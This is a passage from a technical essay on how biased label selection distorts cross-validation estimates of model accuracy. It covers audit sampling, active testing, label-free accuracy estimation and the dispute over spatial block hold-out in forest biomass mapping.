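As in the keyword example, overall accuracy can hide most of a gap when the cases that matter are rare. Suppose a labelled set of 400 messages has 80 harmful ones, and under LOO the model correctly classifies 76 of them and 312 of the 320 benign ones. An audit of 400 random messages also finds 80 harmful ones, but the model correctly classifies only 40 of these, along with 316 of the 320 benign ones. Overall accuracy falls from 97% to 89%, while accuracy on harmful messages falls from 95% to 50%.

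| | LOO on the labelled set | Audit sample | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97% | 89% | 8 points |
| Recall on harmful messages | 95% | 50% | 45 points |
| Recall on benign messages | 97.5% | 98.75% | −1.25 points |

The model is 89% accurate, but its recall on harmful messages, the share of them it classifies correctly, is only 50%. The 95% interval for that recall is wide, about 39% to 61%, because it is based on 80 messages rather than 400. Even its upper end is far below the 95% that LOO reported.

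If only 2% of the target population were harmful, the same model would have an accuracy of 97.8%, slightly above the LOO figure. LOO would then appear to have understated accuracy, even though recall on harmful messages would still be 45 points below the LOO estimate. An audit of 400 random messages would contain only about eight harmful ones. If the model caught four of them, the 95% confidence interval for recall would run from about 16% to 84%. Finding 80 harmful messages would require labelling about 4,000 random messages.

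### Testing only on the random cases

Many labelled sets contain some randomly selected cases along with the non-randomly selected ones. A patent, *Performing Cross-Validation Using Non-Randomly Selected Cases*, describes a version of cross-validation for such sets that trains on both kinds of cases but tests only on the randomly selected ones.

Suppose a team has labelled 200 random messages and 800 chosen by active learning. It splits the random messages into ten folds of 20. In each round it trains on the other 180 random messages and all 800 chosen ones, then tests on the 20. After ten rounds, it has tested on every random message once and on none of the chosen ones. The average accuracy over the ten rounds estimates how well a model trained on nearly all the labels would do on the target population.

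Measuring the gap takes no extra computing under LOO. The analyst runs ordinary LOO on all 1,000 messages, then averages the scores of only the 200 random ones. If the models are right on 60% of the 800 chosen messages and 86% of the random ones, ordinary LOO gives 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 86% = 65.2%, while the estimate for the target population is 86%, give or take 5 points.

Kanebako's remedy reserved the random cases for validation. Testing on them in turn instead lets them be used for training too, but requires more training runs. A reserved sample gives the score of a single model, which can be the one the team deploys.

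The estimate is slightly biased if the random cases influenced which other cases were labelled, as they usually do in active learning. A held-out random message has then influenced which messages are in the training set, even though its own label isn't there. The bias is probably small when there are many random cases, and a fresh audit sample avoids it.

### Rehearsing the selection on older data

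A team without an audit sample may have an older dataset in which every case has a label. It can then imitate the selection on that dataset and compare the three scores there:

1. Set aside a random part of the old data to stand in for the target population.
2. Apply the selection rule to the rest, for example by keeping only messages that contain a keyword, and hide the other labels.
3. Run LOO on the selected cases for score a, and test a model trained on them on the part set aside for score b.
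4. Run LOO on a random set of the same size for score c.
5. Repeat all this with many random draws and average the results.

*Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) measures this gap using simulated data for medical prediction, where the model's true accuracy was 75%. All six performance measures came out too high when easy cases were more likely to be labelled, and too low when hard cases were. When selection depended on the true answer, accuracy and AUROC didn't change, but precision did. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are positive, rises when positive cases are over-represented. A team that checks only accuracy could miss this error.

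A rehearsal needs no new labels, and repeating it can make random error very small. Fan and Davidson's deletion test was a rehearsal with a single draw, and its small test sets made the gaps hard to interpret. A control run helps with interpretation. The team replaces the selection rule with random selection and checks that a − b averages close to zero. Roth similarly compared two correct procedures that differed only in their random seed. Random forests' AUROC typically varied by 0.003 between seeds, and which of two algorithms did better changed in about 10% of cases.

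In a rehearsal, the team can imitate only the selection it knows about. It can repeat a keyword search exactly, but not a loan officer's unrecorded impressions. The unselected cases may also be harder or easier in the old data than in the new. In Kozodoi and colleagues' simulation, the error in the share of bad loans was several times as large as on Monedo's real loans, probably in part because the simulated lender accepted only 15% of applicants, a smaller share than Monedo did. Unless the imitation is close, a rehearsal is therefore better evidence of the error's direction than of its size.

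### Auditing with fewer labels

An audit doesn't have to give every case the same chance of selection, as long as the team knows each case's chance and corrects for it. Sawade and colleagues use this to reduce the number of labels. Their method gives each case in a large unlabelled pool a probability q of being the next one drawn, with higher values where the model is less certain. The accuracy estimate is a weighted average in which each result counts 1/q:

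estimate = Σ (cᵢ/qᵢ) / Σ (1/qᵢ)

where cᵢ is 1 if the model is right on case i and 0 if it is wrong. A case that was twice as likely to be drawn counts half as much.

Sawade and colleagues also derive the best probabilities. When each result is simply right or wrong, q should be proportional to

√((1 − 2R) × (1 − p) + R²)

where p is the model's confidence in its prediction and R is its overall error rate, which the team estimates beforehand from the model's own confidence.

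In the earlier pool, the model is 95% confident about 80% of the cases and 60% confident about the rest. If that confidence is accurate, R is 12%, and the formula makes each uncertain case about two and a half times as likely to be drawn as each confident one. Of 200 labels, about 124 go to confident cases and 76 to uncertain ones. If the model gets 118 of the confident cases and 46 of the uncertain ones right, the plain average is 82%, which is too low. Counting each confident case two and a half times gives (2.5 × 118 + 46) / (2.5 × 124 + 76) = 88.3%, close to the true 88%.

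The 200 labels here are worth about 240 random ones, which is a modest gain. The gain was larger in Sawade and colleagues' test on spam. They trained a filter on emails received up to February 2008 and audited it on later ones, where its error rate was 2.45%. About 70 chosen labels gave as accurate an estimate as 200 random ones. The intervals from chosen labels were also narrower than those from random labels and closer to the promised coverage, though both kinds missed the true error rate too often on small samples. At an error rate of 2.45%, a random sample of 50 contains no errors about 29% of the time, and the usual interval then shrinks to a single point.

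The method did worse than random sampling for naive Bayes, a simple classifier that is often extremely confident when it is wrong. The method rarely drew those confident mistakes. Weighting still corrects for this on average, but a mistake with a tiny q gets a very large weight when it is drawn, which makes the estimate erratic.

Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, deal with overconfidence by choosing cases with a second model, the surrogate. The surrogate can disagree with the model under test, and for accuracy the method draws cases in proportion to the surrogate's probability that the tested model is wrong. They recommend retraining it on the audit labels as they arrive. They also draw each case at most once, which requires different weights. For the m-th of M labels from a pool of N cases, the weight is

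v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1)

If all the remaining cases are equally likely to be drawn next, v is 1 and the estimate is an ordinary average. If the team labels the whole pool, v is also 1 for every case, and the estimate is exact. This estimate is unbiased for any number of labels, whereas Sawade and colleagues' estimate becomes unbiased only as the number grows.

Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, applied active testing to language models that classify text, including hate speech. They chose which cases to label using a surrogate model that was often much smaller than the model under test. The squared error of the estimate was typically 32% lower than with random sampling, about the same improvement as labelling 50% more cases. The method did badly for one combination of model and dataset, which they traced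 to a large number of wrong labels. Their 95% intervals, which a team can calculate from a single audit, contained the true value 88% of the time.

*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* further reduces the number of human labels needed by using cheap labels, for instance from another AI model, for every case in the pool. It first scores the tested model against the cheap labels over the whole pool, then uses the human labels to correct that score for errors in the cheap ones. For a fixed strength of correction, the estimate stays unbiased even if the cheap labels are poor, because the human labels remove their errors on average. If scores against the cheap and human labels have a correlation of 0.8, the best strength cuts the variance by 64%, so matching that precision without cheap labels would take nearly three times as many human labels. If the cheap labels are poor, too strong a correction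 makes the estimate noisier than it would be without them.

An audit that selects items with unequal probabilities gives score b but not score c, because running LOO on it would mean training on another biased set. A team that also wants to know how much accuracy it loses by training on biased data needs a random sample.

Sampling with unequal chances also helps less with rare cases that the model misses confidently. Suppose a pool of 10,000 messages contains 200 harmful ones, and the model flags 222 messages, 100 of them harmful. A team with 400 labels checks all 222 flagged messages and a random 178 of the 9,778 that the model passed. It will find about two of the 100 missed harmful messages, and each one will count as 55 in its estimate. If it finds one, it will estimate recall at 65%, and if it finds three, 38%. About 16% of the time it will find none and estimate recall at 100%.

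Suppose the 1,000 passed messages that the model rated most suspicious contain 80 of the 100 misses. Labelling 150 of them would find about 12 misses, each representing fewer than seven. The remaining 28 labels would be spread over the other 8,778 messages, which contain only 20 misses, so the team would almost never find one. Those 20 are the messages without the keyword in the earlier example, and the team can count them reliably only by labelling far more messages.

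## What can unlabelled cases from the target population show?

Labels are expensive, but organisations often already have the inputs of unlabelled cases from the target population. A company that filters messages has millions that nobody has labelled, and a lender has the application form of everyone it turned down. These cases can show how the labelled set's inputs differ from the target population's. To learn anything about accuracy from them, an analyst has to assume something about their missing labels.

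### A classifier that tells the two sets apart

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe a way to check whether two samples come from the same distribution. Applied to a labelled set, it works like this:

1. Take equal numbers of labelled cases and target cases, ignore the answers, and mark each case with the set it came from.
2. Shuffle them and hold some out.
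3. Train a classifier on the rest to predict the mark.
4. Measure its accuracy on the held-out cases.
5. Compare the result with 50%, the accuracy of guessing, which is all any classifier can manage if the two sets have the same distribution.

With 200 held-out cases, a score above about 56% would occur by chance only 5% of the time. Small differences are easy to miss at this sample size. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, a classifier whose long-run accuracy is 55% would pass the 5% threshold about 41% of the time with 200 held-out cases and 94% with 1,000, where the threshold is lower. In one of their experiments, a test using a small neural network detected a difference between papers from different fields of a machine learning conference in every trial, and wrongly reported one in 0.2% of trials when both samples came from the same field.

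The held-out accuracy also measures how different the inputs are. In the earlier example, 90% of labelled cases and 50% of target cases are easy. If the inputs reveal which cases are easy, the best guess is "labelled" for every easy case and "target" for every hard one, which is right 70% of the time.

Under selection on inputs, if the best possible classifier for telling labelled from unlabelled cases has accuracy t, any fixed model's accuracy on the labelled and target populations can differ by at most 2t − 1, which is 40 points here. LOO actually overstated accuracy by 14 points, because the model's accuracy differs by only 35 points between easy and hard cases, and 0.4 × 35 = 14. A real classifier may be less accurate than the best possible one, so a limit calculated from its accuracy can be too low.

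A score well above 50% shows that the inputs differ, but not that LOO overstates accuracy. If a team exported its labelled messages in January and the target messages in June, the date alone would separate them perfectly, even if the model ignores dates and does equally well on both. As *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (2022) explains, differences in inputs bias the accuracy estimate when those inputs are associated with the model's errors. An analyst can look at which inputs the classifier relied on and which target cases it identified most confidently. The labelled set lacks cases like these, so they are good candidates for labelling.

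A score near 50% does not guarantee that the LOO estimate is accurate either. In the income survey, high earners were half as likely to answer as other people. Suppose that half of the people in every profile are high earners. Then every profile has the same response rate, so the respondents' inputs have the same distribution as the population's. But only a third of respondents are high earners, so a model learns to predict "not a high earner" for everyone. LOO estimates its accuracy at 67%, but its accuracy in the population is 50%.

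### Ranking models with ReverseTesting

Fan and Davidson proposed ReverseTesting for analysts who need to choose between two algorithms and have unlabelled target cases:

1. Train model A and model B on the labelled set, one with each algorithm.
2. Let each model predict the answers for the target cases. This gives two copies of the same cases, one with A's labels and one with B's.
3. Train both algorithms on each copy, which makes four new models.
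4. Test the four new models on the original labelled set, where the true answers are known.
5. If both algorithms do better when trained on B's labels, rank B above A. If both do better with A's labels, rank A above B. Otherwise make no decision.

Comparing two algorithms takes six training runs, usually far fewer than LOO.

Fan and Davidson report that ReverseTesting chose correctly 84% of the time, compared with 68% for ten-fold cross-validation and 40% for LOO. These figures combine 30 pairs of algorithms from their deletion test with 20 places in the newsgroup rankings (the paper's tables list 24). On the newsgroups, ReverseTesting and ten-fold cross-validation made three errors each. LOO made 15, all on the four newsgroup pairs with the suspect SVM scores. If those scores are mistakes, LOO's overall figure would be about 70%.

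The gain over ten-fold cross-validation therefore comes entirely from the 30 deliberately biased pairs. ReverseTesting ordered 25 of them correctly and two wrongly, and made no decision on three. Ten-fold cross-validation got 17 right and LOO 15. Some of the test sets were tiny, so the correct order is uncertain for those pairs. The charity and credit card data are better evidence because each has tens of thousands of test cases. On those data, ReverseTesting ordered all 12 pairs correctly, and ten-fold cross-validation ordered seven correctly.

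ReverseTesting ranks models without estimating their accuracy. The scores in step 4 measure how the four new models perform on the labelled set. An analyst can therefore learn that B is better than A without learning whether B is right 90% of the time or 60%.

The method relies on more accurate labels producing a more accurate second model. Fan and Davidson allow for exceptions, such as algorithms that behave unreasonably and problems where cases with the same inputs often have different answers. The method can also pick the worse model because it scores the second models on the biased labelled set. In the earlier example, rule A is right for 95% of town customers and 60% of country customers, and rule B is right for 60% and 95% respectively. If country customers are 60% of the target population but still only 10% of the labelled set, B is the better model, with a true accuracy of 81% against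 74%. But if the second models exactly reproduce the labels they were trained on, they score the same on the labelled set as the rules themselves, 91.5% for A and 63.5% for B, so ReverseTesting picks A.

When the copying is perfect, the method only compares how well A and B fit their own training data, which is a worse guide than LOO. Fan and Davidson say their reasoning can fail if selection is very skewed over a large part of the inputs, but it held about 99.9% of the time in their simulations with yes-or-no inputs.

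Later work developed the idea into reverse validation, which *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) traces to Zhong and colleagues. It holds out a fold of the labelled set throughout and tests the second model on that fold, so a model can't score well just by memorising its training data, but the fold still comes from the biased set. *Gotta Adapt 'Em All* (2018) tried a variant on recognising cars in surveillance images, and found "limited correctness" in the assumption that a better first model leads to a better second one. *Reverse Classification Accuracy* (2017) successfully applies the idea to programs that outline organs in medical scans. It trains a second classifier on one predicted outline and tests it on scans with known outlines. The second classifier's results could predict the quality of individual outlines.

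### Predicting accuracy from the model's confidence

Most classifiers attach a probability to each prediction. A classifier is calibrated if its predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other confidence level. Its average confidence on the target cases then equals its accuracy there. In the easy and hard example, a calibrated model would be 95% confident about easy cases and 60% confident about hard ones. Its average confidence over the target population would be 77.5%, which is the true accuracy, whereas the LOO estimate is 91.5%.

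Neural networks are often overconfident, so Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, use confidence only to set a threshold. If a model is right on 90% of held-out labelled cases, their method, average thresholded confidence, finds the confidence level that 10% of those cases fall below, say 0.72. If 25% of the target cases fall below 0.72, the predicted accuracy is 75%. The method works if the share of cases below the threshold matches the model's error rate in both the labelled set and the target population, even if predictions made with 0.72 confidence aren't right 72% of the time.

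In their tests on new versions of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the estimates were off by 0.8 points on average, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. The estimates were much worse when the test images showed kinds of thing missing from the training data. On one collection of man-made objects, they were off by an average of 10 points for familiar kinds and 18 for new ones, compared with 30 for average confidence on the new kinds.

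In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) trained image classifiers to recognise broad categories such as "dog", then tested them on subtypes missing from the training images. One standard network, ResNet-50, was right on 91.0% of held-out images of familiar subtypes and 60.7% of unfamiliar ones, but its average confidence fell only from 93.4% to 82.3%. Average confidence would therefore have overstated its accuracy on unfamiliar subtypes by 22 points, not much better than the 30-point error from cross-validation on the familiar ones. When Su and colleagues instead blurred or otherwise damaged images until accuracy fell by the same amount, confidence fell much further, by an average of 17.3 points over four datasets, compared with 9.9 for unfamiliar subtypes.

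The keyword example has the same weakness, because a model trained on those labels would classify every message without the keyword as benign with near certainty.

In recent comparisons, accuracy estimates from unlabelled cases were typically off by several points. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, tested estimators on 18 groups of shifted images. Average confidence was off by 12.3 points, thresholded confidence by about 8.5, and their own method by 6.5. Their method compares the model's predictions with a blend of that model's probabilities and those of CLIP, a general model trained on pictures and captions from many sources. No method was best in every case. On handwritten digits, average confidence was off by 2 points and the new method by 12.

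Errors in accuracy estimates grow when the classes are unbalanced. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, trained a classifier on photographs in which the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest. When they tested it only on the two rarest classes, accuracy estimates were off by 27.0 points on average. Adjusting the confidence separately for each predicted class reduced the average error to 21.7 points.

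Bahi's *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) examines models that predict facts about items in a network from the features of each item and its neighbours. Bahi added noise to the features and estimated accuracy without labels. On a network of Amazon products, the estimate was 81%, but the true accuracy was 38%.

### Why the data cannot settle the question

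Suppose a team has labelled 100 spam emails and 100 genuine ones. Sixty of the spam emails contain a link, and none of the genuine ones do. The model learns to classify emails with a link as spam and the rest as genuine, and its LOO accuracy is 160 out of 200, or 80%. The team also has a million unlabelled emails from the target population, of which 12% contain a link.

Here are two populations that would produce exactly these data:

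- **Selection on inputs.** Emails with links were more likely to get a label, whether or not they were spam. Among emails without a link, 40 in 140 are therefore spam in the population too, as in the labelled set. The model is right about all the emails with links and 71.4% of the rest, so its accuracy is 74.9%.
- **Selection on the label alone.** Spam was more likely to get a label, whether or not it had a link. As in the labelled set, 60% of spam has a link. Since 12% of all emails have one, 20% of emails are spam. The model misses the 8% of emails that are spam without a link, so its accuracy is 92%.

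LOO overstates accuracy by 5 points in the first population and understates it by 12 in the second. Any method that uses only the labelled set and the unlabelled inputs receives the same data in both cases, so it must give the same answer, which will be wrong by at least 8.5 points in one of them. Another million unlabelled emails would make the 12% estimate more precise but wouldn't reduce this minimum error. Average confidence gives 74.9%, because using a model that has learned the labelled proportions implicitly assumes selection on inputs.

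If the labelled set is a tiny part of the population and we assume nothing about how its cases were selected, the true accuracy could be almost anything from 0% to 100%. Unlabelled data also can't always show which of two models is more accurate, because either could be right on the cases where they disagree.

Garg and colleagues prove more generally that, without restrictions on the model, its target accuracy can be worked out only if the data and the assumptions together determine how answers relate to inputs in the target population. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about classifiers that return several plausible labels instead of one, and its proof also covers methods that use random choices.

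### What each method assumes

Every method that says something about accuracy therefore needs an assumption about the missing answers.

| Method | What it estimates | Added assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test | Whether the inputs differ | None about the answers |
| Reweighting by inputs | Accuracy | Selection depends only on the inputs, and every kind of target case can get a label |
| Reweighting by label | Accuracy | Selection depends only on the label |
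| Average confidence | Accuracy | The model is calibrated on the target cases |
| Thresholded confidence | Accuracy | The share of target cases below the threshold equals the share the model gets wrong |
| Comparison with an outside model | Accuracy | What the outside model learned elsewhere holds for the target cases |
| ReverseTesting | Which model is better | Better labels give better second models, even when the biased set does the scoring |

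Methods of this kind commonly assume that the relation between inputs and answers is unchanged, as *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes. But *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes cases where this assumption holds and the labelled and target inputs look similar by a standard measure, yet an algorithm given labelled cases and unlabelled target cases is likely to be wrong more than half the time. This can happen when the labelled and target cases have no inputs in common, because knowing that the relation is unchanged then doesn't help predict the target answers.

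A few labels can often distinguish between two populations when a million unlabelled cases can't. If the team labelled 50 randomly chosen emails without links, it would expect about 14 to be spam in the first population and about five in the second.

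## Does holding out whole groups or regions give a truer figure?

Group hold-out is cross-validation that leaves out a whole source, cluster or region at a time. The analyst sorts the labelled examples into groups, such as all the scans of one patient, and tests on each group in turn after training on the others. Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out test of prompt classifiers was a group hold-out, with each public collection as a group.

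Whether holding out whole groups gives a truer figure than LOO depends on how often the model will be used on groups missing from the labelled data. In the earlier example, where all 50 labels came from five of 100 clusters, LOO gave 100% and the true accuracy was 52.5%. Leaving out one cluster at a time gives 50% on average, because the nearest remaining example always belongs to an unrelated cluster. But if the 50 labels come at random from all 100 clusters, the true accuracy is about 70%. LOO then gives 69%, and leaving out clusters still gives 50%.

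Let s be the share of future cases that belong to a group in the labelled set. Then

accuracy = s × (accuracy on known groups) + (1 − s) × (accuracy on new groups)

Holding out whole groups estimates accuracy only on new groups. When each group has many labelled examples, LOO mostly estimates accuracy on known ones. Suppose a clinic's model scores 95% under LOO and 75% when the clinic leaves out whole patients. If 30% of future scans come from patients already in the labelled set, the model's overall accuracy should be about 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 75% = 81%. If other hospitals with different scanners use the model, even 75% may be too high, and the analyst would need data from several hospitals to leave out one at a time.

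Group hold-out also gives a noisier estimate, because its precision depends more on the number of groups than on the number of examples. In the five-cluster example, members of a cluster are so alike that the model will usually get all ten right or all ten wrong. The 50% estimate therefore has a standard error of at least 22 points, although the test covers 50 examples.

### Blocks, clusters and buffers on a map

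Environmental scientists have argued about group hold-out for years, because their field samples tend to clump together and their target is every point on a map. A map has no ready-made groups like patients, so the analyst has to draw them. Mahoney, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Performance of Spatial Cross-Validation Approaches*, describe the main ways of doing so:

- Block hold-out lays a grid over the map and leaves out the points in one square at a time.
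- Cluster hold-out uses an algorithm to gather nearby points into clusters and leaves out one cluster at a time.
- Buffered LOO leaves out a single point and also drops every training point within a set distance of it.

A point near the edge of a block can still have close neighbours in the training set, so some analysts also leave out a buffer around the block. Mahoney and colleagues compared the methods on 100 artificial landscapes. Leaving out regions generally gave better estimates of a model's performance than random folds, and the best estimates came from leaving out neighbouring points together with a buffer around them.

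Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, made the general case in ecology for holding out whole blocks of data. Nearby places resemble each other, as do successive observations of one animal and closely related species. In all their simulations and case studies, Roberts and colleagues found block hold-out "nearly universally more appropriate" than random folds for predicting to new data. They recommend it wherever data are related in these ways, even if the model's errors show no sign of it.

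### Forest biomass in central Africa

In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) showed how much the choice of held-out data can matter. They took forest inventories covering 11.8 million trees in five central African countries and averaged them within about 60,000 squares of one square kilometre. They then trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict tree biomass in each square from satellite images, climate and terrain.

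They scored the model with R², the share of the variation in biomass that it explains:

R² = 1 − Σ(yⱼ − ŷⱼ)² / Σ(yⱼ − ȳ)²

where yⱼ is the true biomass of square j, ŷⱼ is the prediction and ȳ is the average biomass. A perfect model has an R² of 1, and a model that predicts the average everywhere has an R² of 0.

With ten random folds, R² was 0.53 and the typical error was 56.5 tonnes per hectare. Ploton and colleagues then divided the squares into 44 clusters, each up to about 150 km across, and left out one cluster at a time. R² fell to 0.14 and the typical error rose to 77.5 tonnes. Predicting the average everywhere gave an error of 82 tonnes, so the model's predictions were barely better than ones made without any satellite or climate data.

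With ordinary LOO, R² was 0.50. With buffered LOO, it was about 0.15 when the nearest training square was about 50 km away, and close to zero beyond 100 km. Biomass in the data is similar at places up to about 120 km apart. A second random forest that used only each square's coordinates as predictors did about as well as the first at every buffer distance, so the first was probably filling in values from nearby squares too.

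That is strong evidence that the satellite and climate data did little to predict biomass at this scale. It doesn't settle how accurate the map is, because filling in from nearby squares works well close to inventory plots. Suppose half of a map lies within a few kilometres of an inventory plot and the other half lies more than 100 km from one. If biomass has the same average and spread in both halves, R² over the whole map is about 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25. Random folds would give about 0.5, and a 100 km buffer would give about zero.

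### The case against leaving out regions

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) state their conclusion in the title of their reply, *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. They treated an existing biomass map of a 928 by 1,642 km part of the Amazon basin as the truth, so they could calculate any model's real error over the whole area. They drew 500 sample locations, trained a random forest on them and estimated its error in several ways. They repeated this 500 times for each of three sampling designs: a regular grid, random locations and clustered locations.

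Random folds gave nearly unbiased error estimates for the grid and the random locations, but overly optimistic ones for the clustered locations. Cluster hold-out and buffered LOO were too pessimistic for all three designs, buffered LOO severely so. A separate random sample of 500 locations gave the right error on average, with little variation, whichever design supplied the training data.

The size of the buffer helps explain the pessimism. Wadoux and colleagues followed Ploton and colleagues' method and set the buffer at 350 km, slightly more than the distance over which biomass stays similar. With 500 random points in the study area, a typical location on the map is only about 28 km from the nearest point, so buffered LOO tested predictions over more than twelve times the usual distance. For a test point in the middle of the area, the buffer also removed about a quarter of the map from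 the training data.

The two sides mean different things by independence. Ploton and colleagues argue that a test point close to a training point isn't independent of it, because the two have similar values. Wadoux and colleagues reply that a fair test requires only that the test points be selected independently. Some randomly chosen test points may be close to training points, but so is the same proportion of locations on the map. This is also why LOO is nearly unbiased on a random sample, even if some of the examples are alike.

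Wadoux and colleagues also think that leaving out regions has two conflicting aims. The regions must be far enough apart to be independent, but leaving out a large region can remove the only examples of some climate or soil, so the model has to predict for conditions missing from its training data. They know of no proper way to resolve this, and conclude that only a probability sample, in which every location has a known, non-zero chance of selection, guarantees an unbiased figure. An audit sample is the simplest kind of probability sample.

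Critics of holding out whole groups or regions accept that random folds overstate accuracy when samples are strongly clustered, which is the situation that matters most for biased labelling. They disagree with supporters of the method about the remedy.

Mahoney and colleagues defend leaving out regions by arguing that judging a model differs from judging a map. Wadoux and colleagues had already complained that nobody had explained the difference, and that Ploton and colleagues had in practice assessed a map. The distinction seems sound if one states the target. The buffered score measures how well the model predicts biomass 100 km from any measured tree. That is a reasonable thing to want to know, but it differs from the average error of a particular map.

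### Which method came closest under five sampling designs

A year later, the same four critics and one more colleague looked for something better than either method in *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation* (de Bruin, Brus and colleagues, 2022). They used maps of forest biomass and soil carbon in western Europe as the truth, drew about 5,000 locations under each of five sampling designs, and repeated each design 100 times. They then compared random folds and cluster hold-out with three new estimates.

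One of these weights the errors from random folds by sampling intensity, the density of labelled points around each location. A point in a sparsely sampled area counts for more, in proportion to 1 divided by the density. With eᵢ for the error at point i and wᵢ for its weight, the estimated typical error is

√(Σ wᵢeᵢ² / Σ wᵢ)

Suppose half the points lie in a fifth of the map. Points are four times as dense there as elsewhere, so each point elsewhere gets four times the weight. If the average squared error is 100 in the dense part and 200 in the rest, random folds give 150. The weighted average is (100 + 4 × 200) / 5 = 180, which is the true average over the map.

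The other two estimates simulate the error at every point on the map, using a statistical model of how similar errors are at nearby places. One assumes that errors have the same spread everywhere, and the other lets the spread depend on how densely an area was sampled.

| Where the labelled points were | Least biased estimates |
|---|---|
| Random locations | Random folds, weighted random folds and the varying-spread model, almost equally good |
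| Regular grid | The same three |
| Half the points in 20 of 100 zones | Weighted random folds and the varying-spread model |
| 90% of the points in 10 of 100 zones | The same two, but still clearly too optimistic |
| Strongly clustered, with large gaps | Cluster hold-out, though still biased |

Cluster hold-out overstated the error in the first four designs. For the random and grid designs, its estimates missed the true error in all 100 repetitions, while the other methods were nearly always within 10% of it.

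Weighting may have fallen short in the fourth design because it needs a good estimate of the density. The dense zones there have about 81 times as many points per unit of area as the rest. With the same squared errors of 100 and 200, the true average is 190 and random folds give 110. If smoothing lowered the estimated density ratio to 20, the weighted estimate would be about 169. De Bruin and colleagues suggest that better density estimates could reduce the remaining bias. In the fifth design, parts of the map have no labelled points at all, and weighting cannot make up for them.

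For the fifth design, de Bruin and colleagues stretched the layout of Ploton and colleagues' forest plots to fit western Europe. With this layout, every method except cluster hold-out strongly overstated accuracy. So 0.53 was probably much too high for a map of the whole central African forest, and Ploton and colleagues were probably right to distrust it. This doesn't show that cluster hold-out works in general. It still slightly overstated accuracy for forest biomass under this design, and de Bruin and colleagues point out that nobody can tell how large the regions should be to imitate predictions in the unsampled gaps. They would rather collect more samples there or leave the gaps off the map.

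### Choosing folds that match the target

Linnenbrink and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that the folds should be as hard to predict as the map is, rather than independent. This aim avoids the conflict Wadoux and colleagues describe between independence and familiar conditions. Linnenbrink and colleagues measure difficulty by the distance from each location on the map to its nearest labelled point, and choose folds so that the distances from held-out points to their nearest training points have the same distribution.

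Milà and colleagues introduced a leave-one-out version in 2022, called nearest neighbour distance matching. According to *Nearest neighbor distance matching Cross-validation in CAST*, a guide to software that implements it, the method works as follows:

1. Start with ordinary LOO and record each held-out point's distance to its nearest training point.
2. Compare these distances with those from the map's locations to their nearest labelled points.
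3. Where too many held-out points have a close neighbour, remove training points around some of them.
4. Continue until the two sets of distances match as closely as possible.

Suppose two villages 30 km apart each have five labelled points, with about 1 km between neighbours. A fifth of the map is about 1 km from the nearest labelled point, and the rest is about 30 km away. The model is right 90% of the time at 1 km and 60% of the time at 30 km, so its accuracy over the map is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%. LOO tests every point about 1 km from the nearest training point and gives 90%. Leaving out a village at a time tests every point at about 30 km and gives 60%. Distance matching keeps the neighbours of two held-out points in the training data and removes the whole village around the other eight, which gives 66%.

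When the labelled points are spread randomly or evenly, there is nothing to remove and the method is the same as ordinary LOO.

Matching one point at a time is slow, so Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024) developed a k-fold version in *kNNDM CV*. It first tests whether the labelled points are clustered relative to the map, and uses random folds if they aren't. Otherwise it tries up to 100 ways of grouping nearby points into folds, from a few large regions to many small clusters, and keeps the one whose distances are closest to the map's. It measures closeness by the Wasserstein distance, which amounts to sorting both sets of distances and averaging the differences between them. For 4,000 strongly clustered points, the k-fold version cut the computing time from 4.8 days to 1.2 minutes.

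They tested both versions on an artificial variable over the Iberian peninsula, with 100 labelled points, five sampling designs and 100 repetitions. Both gave fairly reliable estimates for every design. Random folds were reliable when the points were randomly placed but not when they were clustered, and cluster hold-out was usually too pessimistic. Estimates were closer to the truth when the distances matched better, and the quality of the match explained at least 60% of the variation in the size of the error.

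The match was a weaker guide when they repeated the test on de Bruin and colleagues' biomass data, where it explained only 28% of the variation. Under the most strongly clustered design, both the k-fold version and cluster hold-out were too optimistic. The number of folds also matters. For strongly clustered points in Iberia, two folds matched the distances best but gave too pessimistic an estimate, probably because each model trained on only half the data. Four or six folds gave better estimates.

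The 2026 simulation by Linnenbrink and colleagues used the Amazon map again and ran four sampling designs 100 times each. The labelled points were random, biased towards some areas, clustered, or confined to a different region from the one the model had to predict. Distance matching was reliable for the first three designs. Block hold-out tested the model at much longer distances than the map required in those three, and it matched the map's distances well only in the fourth, where the model had to predict a new region.

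In the new region, however, every form of cross-validation was too optimistic, even those that matched the distances well. The new region may have an unfamiliar climate and soil, while a held-out point just as far from its training data can have familiar ones. Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy only for the part of the map where conditions resemble those in the labelled set, which they call the area of applicability. Their estimates came closer to the true error when they left out locations outside this area. They also agree with Wadoux and colleagues that only a probability sample of the target gives an unbiased figure, and they treat all forms of cross-validation as substitutes for one.

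### Folds cannot change which cases have labels

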